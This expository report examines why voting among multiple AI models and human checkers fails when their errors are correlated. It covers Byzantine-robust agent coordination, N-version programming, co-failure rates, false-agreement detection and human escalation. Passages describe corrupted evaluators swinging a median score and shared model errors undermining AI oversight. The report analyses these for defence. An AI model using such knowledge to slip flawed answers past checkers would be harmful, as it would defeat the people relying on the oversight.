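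The filter of Lee and colleagues guarantees only a minimum score for the answers an agent keeps. If the agent has at most three unreliable neighbours and the network has enough connections, each answer it keeps will score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. A high-scoring wrong answer will therefore get through. They also warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. Their liars reused wrong answers from a weaker model and did not write arguments designed to fool the agents scoring them.

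In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), up to nine workers answer a question, and separate evaluator models score each answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all of them. An extreme score has limited influence on this median, though it can shift an average a long way. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

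The system was right on 71 of 100 academic questions. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two schemes in which the group votes on one leader's proposal, but they calculated those figures by assuming that the leader's answer ranked about a third of the way or halfway down the list.

Jo and Park also tested corrupted evaluators on a single question with ten answers, one of them from a corrupted worker. They started with eight honest evaluators and added corrupted ones, who gave that worker's answer full marks and every other answer zero. The system still picked a correct answer with six corrupted evaluators, but it picked the corrupted answer with seven, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. The honest evaluators disagreed a lot, which makes a median easier to shift. Their scores for one correct answer ranged from 19 to 100, and an incorrect answer outranked two correct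 ones. The corrupted answer was also easy to recognise, since Jo and Park made such answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers.

### Checking answers instead of counting them

The bound of 3f + 1 assumes that recipients cannot tell from a message's content whether it is true. A lieutenant who receives the order "attack" cannot tell from the word alone that the commander said "retreat". But an agent that receives a solution to a mathematics problem can check it by working through it. Groups of agents that do this have evidence beyond the number of votes, so their results don't contradict the bound.

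For questions that are easy to check, one honest worker can be enough. Suppose any worker who spots a wrong answer can prove it to a trusted official, for instance by pointing to the right row on page 112. A corrupted answer then survives only if every worker on the committee is corrupted or an honest one overlooks it. If 20% of the pool is corrupted and committees have eight workers, the chance that at least one committee in the tree is entirely corrupted is below 0.3%. Majority voting needs committees of 41 to keep the chance of a corrupted majority below 1%.

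The official's time then becomes the limit. About 83% of committees of eight include at least one corrupted worker, who can dispute a correct answer. In the worst case, the official would have to settle more than 900 disputes in a tree of 1,111 nodes. Excluding workers who raise false alarms would reduce this number, but it could also exclude honest workers who made a mistake and discourage the rest from disputing answers.

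Higher in the tree, an objection may be as hard to judge as the answer itself. Judging whether chapter 4 as a whole shows that the drug is safe for the liver means weighing many pieces of evidence, which a skilled liar can present selectively. If honest workers and officials cannot detect this, the ministry has to go back to counting votes, which again requires an honest majority on every committee.

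## Errors that voters share

Honest workers can outvote a correct colleague if they make the same mistake. If two of three careful workers read the wrong row because of the layout of page 112, both report 41 and the ministry accepts that answer. When workers tend to make mistakes on the same questions, the benefit of voting depends on how strongly their errors are correlated and how often all of them are wrong at once.

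### Programs that failed together

Software engineers were already studying this problem in the 1970s. Using three identical computers protects a system against a hardware failure in one of them, but if all three run the same program, they share its bugs. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The proposal relied on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

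Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. The programs read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

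Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all affected programs from both universities, so the teaching at one of them can't explain the faults. Four students checked whether two angles were equal by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is zero. Both mistakes came from parts of the problem that were easy to get wrong, not from the specification.

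Voting still helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three lost its correct majority on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups of three would have failed on about one input in a million.

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and proponent of N-version programming, disputed the experiment, as did three former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

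The critics said that the students had not followed the strict development rules the method requires, and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. The students' programs also failed far less often than those in the critics' experiments, where failure rates had been published. Stricter methods might still reduce shared faults, as the critics claimed, but nobody had shown this in a controlled comparison.

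Another objection was that the task was too small to allow much variety. Its specification ran to six pages, compared with 64 in a later UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which leaves programmers less freedom to differ. The critics also pointed out that their own programs contained very few identical faults. But Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults could make programs go wrong on the same input, which is when a vote fails.

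The critics also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. Their experiment counted a failure whenever most programs in a group were wrong, even if the wrong outputs differed and none of them could win the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a missile defence system, but the objection has some merit for a question tree, because the ministry can treat a split vote as a reason to look again.

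A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities also produced results inconsistent with independent failures. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) reported them in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, whose co-authors included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by another of the critics and two colleagues, still calls the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

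Knight and Leveson studied one small application and concluded only that calculations which assume versions fail independently may overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method fails. The cost of writing a program several times kept the method rare for decades, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again. Language models also make extra votes in a question tree cheap.

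### The effective number of votes

The error correlation between two workers, φ, compares how often both are wrong on the same question with how often this would happen by chance. It is the ρ in the formula from *The Six Sigma Agent*. When two workers have the same error rate ε and one of them is wrong, the other is also wrong with probability ε + φ(1 − ε). If ε is 1% and φ is 0.391, this probability is about 40%, compared with 1% for independent workers.

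In a panel of k workers, the share who are wrong averages ε but varies from question to question, and the majority is wrong when that share exceeds one half. If the workers err independently, the variance of the share is ε(1 − ε)/k, so the share varies less in a larger panel and the majority is more reliable.

Correlation adds to the variance. In the variance of the total number of errors, each worker contributes ε(1 − ε), and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of workers contributes φ·ε(1 − ε). Dividing by k² turns the number of errors into a share:

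variance = (ε(1 − ε)/k) · (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of n independent workers would have a variance of ε(1 − ε)/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This n is the effective number of votes. For nine voters with an average φ of 0.391, it is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. As the number of voters k grows, n approaches but never exceeds 1/φ, which is about 2.56 here.

| Average error correlation φ | 3 voters | 9 voters | 101 voters | Upper limit |
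|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 101 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

### Nine models worth two votes

The value of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

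The vote of all nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli simulated nine voters with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, and their vote was right about 94% of the time. Like the real models, the simulated voters did worse on pairs that people disagreed about, so that kind of difficulty explains little of the gap between 72% and 94%.

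Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. The nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. An official who sees nine matching answers about page 112 might reasonably stop checking, but on questions like Kohli's, about one in eleven unanimous answers would be wrong.

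On three more sets of questions, including one that asked the models to choose the better of two responses, the effective number of votes was between 2.0 and 2.5, and the best model beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of sentence questions, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But the estimate draws ten labels from the pool of a hundred for each pair of sentences and treats the people as interchangeable, so it does not follow the same ten people across questions. The comparison with models also favours people because the human majority defines the right answer. If most people share a misconception, it counts as correct, and models that avoid it are marked wrong.

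### When the vote loses to its best member

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter because weaker voters outnumber that voter. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%.

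The other models were much less accurate, with scores as low as 57.7%, and they hurt the vote because they made the same mistakes. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Low accuracy alone would not have hurt the vote. The average model was right 74.6% of the time, and by the binomial formula, 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time, easily beating the best model.

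The panel still did almost ten points better than its average member. The ministry can do better by relying on the best model, but it first has to find out which one that is by testing them all on questions with known answers.

A plurality vote depends both on how often models are wrong on the same question, which error correlation measures, and on whether they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with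 12.7% for random choices.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are closer to the truth and tempt anyone who half understands the question. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to the ministry, since matching wrong votes can win whatever causes them to match.

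### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined the link between shared errors and capability more closely. Accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two models that are each right half the time. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

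In one study, researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty does not seem to be the main cause, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and the study does not establish another explanation.

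Panels of better models can still be more accurate despite this trend. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 20% of the time with φ = 0.3, and two strong models are each wrong 5% of the time with φ = 0.6. The weak models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions and the strong ones on only 3.1%. But when the first model in a pair is wrong, the second is right 56% of the time in the weak pair and 38% in the strong pair, so a second model catches a smaller share of the errors in the strong pair.

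Shared errors also weaken checking. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of an answer key and found that this overrated less accurate models, because their mistakes were marked correct whenever the judge had made the same ones. Goel and colleagues saw a similar bias when models judged written answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model of its own family but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

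### Questions that every member gets wrong

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions on which every member of a panel is wrong. On those questions, any rule that picks one of the members' answers must pick a wrong one, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this limit to majority votes, weighted votes and systems that send each question to whichever model seems best suited to it. The limit also applies to an auditor that chooses between finished solutions, but not to a discussion in which someone finds a new answer.

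A vote often falls far short of its limit, which is how often at least one model is right. On the Colombian law questions, that limit was 98.4%, but the vote was right only 84.3% of the time.

The correlations between pairs of workers do not determine β. Chen shows why with a small example, which can be written as two panels of three workers answering four questions.

| Question | Who is wrong in panel A | Who is wrong in panel B |
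|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | all three |
| 2 | first and second | third |
| 3 | first and third | second |
| 4 | second and third | first |

In both panels, each worker is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on one, exactly as often as expected by chance. So φ is 0 and the formula gives three effective votes for each panel. But β is 0 in panel A and 25% in panel B.

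The majority is wrong on three questions in panel A and on only one in panel B, so panel A has the worse vote despite its lower co-failure rate. β limits what the best possible rule could achieve, and φ describes pairs of voters. Neither determines how accurate a particular vote will be, so the ministry has to measure that separately.

In large panels, β depends mostly on the questions that defeat everyone. Suppose a share π of questions misleads every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. For a panel of m models,

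β = π + (1 − π)α^m

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves π unchanged.

Chen looked for questions that every model gets wrong, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1%, and a more detailed version that used every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for panels of two but increasingly too low as Chen added models, as the formula would lead one to expect if no model can answer some questions.

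The 5.2% figure probably overstates the problem for the strongest systems. Chen left out models built to reason at length before answering, and the best model in the pool solved only 83.6% of the problems.

### The effect on a question tree

If every worker gets the same nodes wrong, voting cannot correct those errors, which limits how far it can reduce the failure rate of the ministry's tree. Suppose each node has a 0.1% chance of being one that every worker gets wrong, and a wrong answer at any node makes the final answer wrong. The chance that a tree of 1,111 nodes contains no such node is 0.999^1,111, or 32.9%, so the tree fails about 67% of the time however many votes each node gets. This figure is calculated from assumed values, not measured in an experiment.

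If workers are independently wrong 1% of the time on nodes that aren't misleading, three votes per node give a failure rate of 76%. Seven votes lower it to 67%, and a thousand would lower it no further. Without the misleading nodes, seven votes would lower it to 0.04%. Separate subtrees don't help either, because the same misleading question appears in each and gets the same wrong answer.

The floor is much lower if the ministry only wants to avoid missing one particular flaw. Four nodes lie on the path from the flaw to the root, and there is a 0.4% chance that at least one of them is a node that every worker gets wrong. This figure assumes that shared errors are no more likely on that path than elsewhere. But flaws that have survived earlier review may have done so because people tend to overlook them.

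To keep the whole tree's failure rate below 1%, no more than about one node in 110,000 can mislead every worker. The ministry would have trouble confirming that its workers meet this standard. To be 95% confident, it would need about 330,000 test questions with known answers, even if it found none that all the workers got wrong.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, make a similar argument about critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They hold that when the required reliability is extremely high, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent, and informal arguments are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

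### Why the measurements differ

The co-failure rates that researchers have found range from practically zero to more than 12%.

| Source | Task | Models | Questions all models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs, three options | 9 | 51 of 1,000 (5.1%) |
| Manrique and colleagues | Colombian law, four options | 15 | 5 of 305 (1.6%) |
| Chen | Competition mathematics, free response | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
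| Chen | Competitive programming, free response | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Chen | Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| Chen | Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The two rows on graduate science use the same source of questions. For every question in the multiple-choice version, at least one model answered correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. For the models and questions common to both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

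Much of this difference probably comes from lucky guesses. If 52 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in a million. A co-failure rate near zero on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't show that any model could answer without guessing. It also doesn't show that majority voting would work, because one lucky guess among 52 answers doesn't win a vote.

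The size of the difference is uncertain. The free-response test used 18 models instead of 52, and smaller panels are more likely to fail together. Chen also had to use five language models to grade the written answers. The co-failure rate was 3.8% when an answer needed only one grader's acceptance to count as correct, and 24.1% when it needed all five.

It also matters whether the voters are different models or repeated samples of one model. On a hard multiple-choice test, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples of the best model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for effective votes, nine samples would be worth 1.2 votes, and nine different models would be worth 2.1. MAKER also used repeated samples of one model, but its errors seldom overlapped. Its prompts supplied the strategy, so most errors were probably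 slips in carrying it out. In contrast, a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will lack it in every sample.

Drawing voters from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors in Kohli's experiment. Models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, and models from different companies averaged 0.39. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

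Models are more likely to all be wrong on hard questions, even when the correlation between their errors changes little. Kohli divided the sentence pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed about them. All nine models were wrong on 5 of the 334 pairs with the least disagreement and on 36 of the 333 with the most. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

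Flaws in the test also cause some joint failures. Manrique and colleagues examined the five legal questions that no model answered correctly. One was about a document that the prompt did not include, another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. In the remaining two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models chose a specific option. Only those two look like clear mistakes by the models. An error in an answer key would likewise make every model appear wrong, so a measured co-failure rate can exaggerate how often models share a real misconception.

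The ministry's own questions can have the same defects, for example when a worker higher in the tree forgets to pass on a page that the voters need. Copying a number from a table is more like a step in the Hanoi puzzle, where joint failures were too rare to spoil a million moves. Judging whether a chapter supports its conclusion is closer to the free-response tests, so the ministry cannot assume that a correlation between voters' errors measured on table lookups will hold for such judgments.

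## Making voters fail differently, and detecting when they do not

If copies of one model all read the wrong row on page 112, the ministry could instead ask models from several companies and hope that they make different mistakes. It could also look for signs of a shared mistake, count the votes differently, or bring in a person. Researchers have tested all these remedies, and most of the gains are small.

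### Mixing model families

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much it helps to draw two checkers from different model families. When both models accept the same false claim, neither raises an objection, and the paper calls this a false agreement. If the models accept shares ε₁ and ε₂ of false claims, and φ is the correlation between their errors, then

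false agreement = ε₁ε₂ + φ · √(ε₁(1 − ε₁)) · √(ε₂(1 − ε₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. Suppose the ministry's first checker accepts 20% of false claims, and the ministry must choose a second from three candidates.

| Second checker | ε₂ | φ | By chance | From correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
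| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The more accurate checker is the best choice even though its errors are more correlated with the first checker's. Higher accuracy shrinks both terms, while switching to a different model family shrinks only the second. A checker that accepts 20% of false claims would need a correlation of about 0.15 with the first checker to do as well.

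The experiment behind the table's correlations used 15 open-weight models from five families and five sets of claims. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activity using probes, simple classifiers they had trained on claims with known answers. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, and false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the correlation was also lower across families than within them (0.35 versus 0.42), but false agreement was higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

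Part of that rise came from two families that contained only one model each. These models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement on the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and across families. But the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the ministry would learn much more by testing particular pairs on claims like its own than by looking at who made the models.

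The same experiment also shows how much accuracy matters. When both accepted the same number of claims, probes produced fewer false agreements than the models' direct yes-or-no answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%). Nearly all of the difference came from the chance term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the direct answers.

Changing the prompt does even less to make voters fail differently. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the options and made the models' sampling more random, but the nine models were still worth only 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered it to 1.93, because the best models made mistakes on the same hard items. Meyerson and colleagues suggested rewording for steps in the Hanoi puzzle where errors persist.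 This might still help when a model misreads a list, but Kohli's results give little reason to expect it to correct errors of judgement.

### Asking about the opposite claim

Measuring false agreement normally requires claims with known answers, which the ministry may not have. Gorbett and colleagues therefore propose pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one, and this error can be counted without knowing which claim is false.

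In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check finds those six. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Their answers are then consistent, and the check can't distinguish them from two models agreeing on the truth. The real rate of false agreement is 10%, but the check can show only that it is at least 6%.

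Further analysis of the votes can find the other four only with an assumption about which claims are true. If the true and false claims in those pairs were swapped, the models would be right, but every vote would be the same. The incomplete table on page 112 would cause careful workers to make this kind of consistent mistake.

On the four sets of claims with suitable opposites, the check at first found 71% to 98% of the false agreements in the models' direct answers. Many of the models tended to answer yes to almost anything, which makes contradictions common, and correcting for this lowered the range to between 30% and 78%. For probes it was 5% to 77%, partly because the team had trained them on both claims in each pair, which made them more consistent. A low count of contradictions can therefore reflect consistent checkers rather than few shared errors.

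The ministry would also have to make sure that the two statements in each pair contradict each other. "The table lists 14 cases" and "the table lists more than ten cases" can both be true, so a model that accepts both has made no mistake.

### Looking for shared errors inside the models

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector that uses the internal activity of both models to rank the claims they both accepted by how likely each is to be false. On new claims from a dataset it had trained on, the detector ranked a random false claim above a random true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar datasets, it did so only 64% to 66% of the time. For some pairs of models the rate was below 50%, so reviewers following the ranking would tend to check true claims before false ones.

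For short factual statements, a reviewer who read the top tenth of the detector's list would find 78% of the false agreements if the detector had been trained on similar statements, and 38% if it had been trained on other material. The ministry would therefore need many checked claims from reports like this one to train a detector it could rely on.

A detector that read only the better of the two models did just as well as one that read both. Probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones did better, at 90%. Shared errors seem to leave no distinctive signal in the pair of models, and the best way to find them is again to use a more accurate checker.

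### Changing the number of approvals needed

A simple majority treats both kinds of mistake alike. For the ministry, approving a flawed claim could harm patients, while rejecting a sound one leads to a second look. In this example, five workers with independent errors each approve 90% of sound claims and 20% of flawed ones, and approving a flawed claim is 100 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The table shows the expected results for 2,000 sound claims and 100 flawed ones, counting each rejected sound claim as one unit of loss.

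| Approvals needed | Sound claims rejected | Flawed claims approved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 17 | 5.8 | 596 |
| 4 of 5 | 163 | 0.7 | 230 |
| 5 of 5 | 819 | 0.03 | 822 |

Requiring four approvals is clearly best here. Correlation weakens a strict rule's protection, because workers who share a mistake tend to approve the same flawed claims. If the five workers always voted alike, they would approve 20% of flawed claims under any of the three rules.

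Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Li and Hai used half of the items to estimate how often each model approved good and bad items and how strongly the votes were correlated. They then chose a threshold for each committee and measured its losses on the other half, for several ratios of the two costs.

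On their scale, a simple majority lost 60.25 units on average. Choosing the threshold by cost, as if the votes were independent, lowered the loss to 52.50. Including the correlations changed the threshold in 41% of cases and lowered the loss to 50.77. More than four fifths of the total gain therefore came from taking the costs into account, which is much easier to do. The test and estimation items came from the same four benchmarks, so the gain could be smaller on a different kind of report.

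In Li and Hai's theory, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by eight voters out of nine when votes on bad items are more strongly correlated than votes on good ones. Suppose nine workers each independently approve a sound claim 75% of the time. All nine approve 7.5% of sound claims, and exactly eight approve 22.5%. Suppose also that 5% of flawed claims mislead everyone, and that each worker independently approves the other flawed claims 25% of the time. All nine then approve 5% of flawed claims, but exactly eight approve only about 0.01%. Exactly eight approvals are therefore about 2,300 times as likely for a sound claim as for a flawed one, while nine approvals are only 1.5 times as likely.

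### Weighting voters by accuracy

A majority vote also treats good and bad workers alike. In an earlier example, adding two assistants who are each wrong 20% of the time to an official who is wrong 1% of the time made the result less accurate. Weighting the votes fixes this. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a worker who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for the official and 1.4 for each assistant. The two assistants can then no longer outvote the official, though four could.

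The ministry can set such weights only if it knows how accurate its workers are. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates their accuracy from the votes alone. It can start by treating the majority's answers as correct and counting how often each worker disagrees with them. It then gives the more reliable workers more weight, recalculates the answers, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

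The standard version assumes that workers' errors are independent. When workers share errors, the method overestimates their accuracy because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. For example, a panel might consist of three identical copies of a model that is wrong 20% of the time and two independent workers who are each wrong 10% of the time. The copies win every majority vote, so the method estimates their error rate at zero and gives them all the weight. The panel is then right 80% of the time, whereas counting the three copies as one vote would make it right 95.4% of the time.

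The method did little to improve the accuracy of real panels. On Kohli's main set of sentence pairs, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority. On another set, it beat the majority by 0.8 points. Weights based on known answers did hardly better, and neither approach closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on false agreement without an answer key. On film reviews, the true rate exceeded the estimated limit for about two thirds of model pairs.

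*AGORA* (2026) describes a newer method for weighting judges who give graded scores. Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. The newer method still learns only from the judges' scores and, according to the paper, inherits any bias they all share.

Other methods try to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics that gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly their votes tend to agree. If these numbers are the same whether the right answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the right answer. In an extreme case from the paper, each judge says yes half the time whatever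 the truth is, so no single vote carries any information, but the judges mostly vote the same way when the right answer is yes and split when it is no. A rule that uses the size of the majority becomes almost perfect as the panel grows, while any method that assumes independence does no better than guessing.

Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than the older methods on three real tasks with six models. Kohli had less success with weights based on measured correlations, which closed about a fifth of the gap on one set of questions but did worse than a plain majority on another.

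### Sending split votes to a person

The ministry can also pass a question to an official when the vote is close. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 pairs of sentences, and their majority was wrong on about 250 of those. A person who reviewed every split vote could in principle have corrected all of these errors, but would have had to read two thirds of the material. The 29 errors on which all nine models agreed would have gone through without review.

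Escalating split votes can miss a much larger share of errors. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three models wrongly ruled for or against a claim when the evidence conflicted. In 13 cases, one model had noticed the conflict but the other two outvoted it, so escalating every split would have caught the error. The other 14 verdicts were unanimous, so it would have missed them.

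Agreement among repeated answers from one model can be even less informative. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which students in a graduate course collected 50 answers to each question from models in the gpt-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers matched in 77% of cases, and the common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was about as accurate but agreed with itself less often, which made its agreement a better sign that an answer was correct. These are old models, and newer ones will get more of the questions right, but the comparison shows that a model can be more consistent without being more accurate.

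*Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a more careful version, in which the system estimates its confidence in each judgement and escalates those where its confidence is too low. It guarantees a chosen level of agreement with human judges. This helps when human judgement is a good standard, but not on questions that mislead people as well.

Escalation also gives developers a reason to preserve disagreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure for finding and rewriting the parts of a grading guide that model judges interpret differently. On a set of summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more often, but their ratings were no closer to those of human experts. A ministry that used this procedure would get fewer split votes, and so fewer warnings, from a panel that was no more accurate.

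### Panels of people and models

People could be better second voters than another model because they tend to make different mistakes from the first model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, to models and to groups of three people. Errors correlated at 0.41 between the people and a model, compared with 0.60 between two models. Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and the groups 62.5%, but picking whichever of the two was right on each task would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

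It is difficult to tell whether to trust the person or the model. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination with hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that models were on average 19 points more accurate than people across nine datasets, and that combining the two added at most 0.3 points.

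An earlier experiment at Google DeepMind had more success. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a model check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy, voting up to 50 times on each. The model was right 87.7% of the time and a majority of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the model's votes agreed, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This worked because the model's accuracy dropped more sharply than the raters' accuracy when its votes were split. By these figures, however, about 125 of the model's 236 errors were on sentences where its votes mostly agreed, which this method did not give to people.

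Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a simpler rule that needs no measure of confidence. A person and a model answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If people are right 80% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the rule is right 91.2% of the time and uses an average of 1.3 people per question. A majority vote of three people is right 89.6% of the time and uses an average of 2.3 people if the third votes only when the first two disagree.

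On six real datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos, the rule beat a three-person majority by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It was less accurate than the model alone on all six. It also accepts any answer on which the first person and the model agree, so the second person never sees a mistake they share. Larger mixed groups may do better. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports that groups of people and strong models beat groups of only people or only models, because the people corrected errors the models shared.

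This benefit depends on people reaching their own view. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, some people chose from a list of answers that Sonnet had suggested. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong alone, groups of unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, and groups with the list only 20.6%. Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by showing people the search results and quotations that the model had found, without its verdict or reasoning. This raised the accuracy of the combined system from 89.3% to 91.3%, although the help stopped working once the raters had gained practice. An official settling a split vote about page 112 should therefore see the page before seeing how the models voted.

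## Questions that mislead every copy

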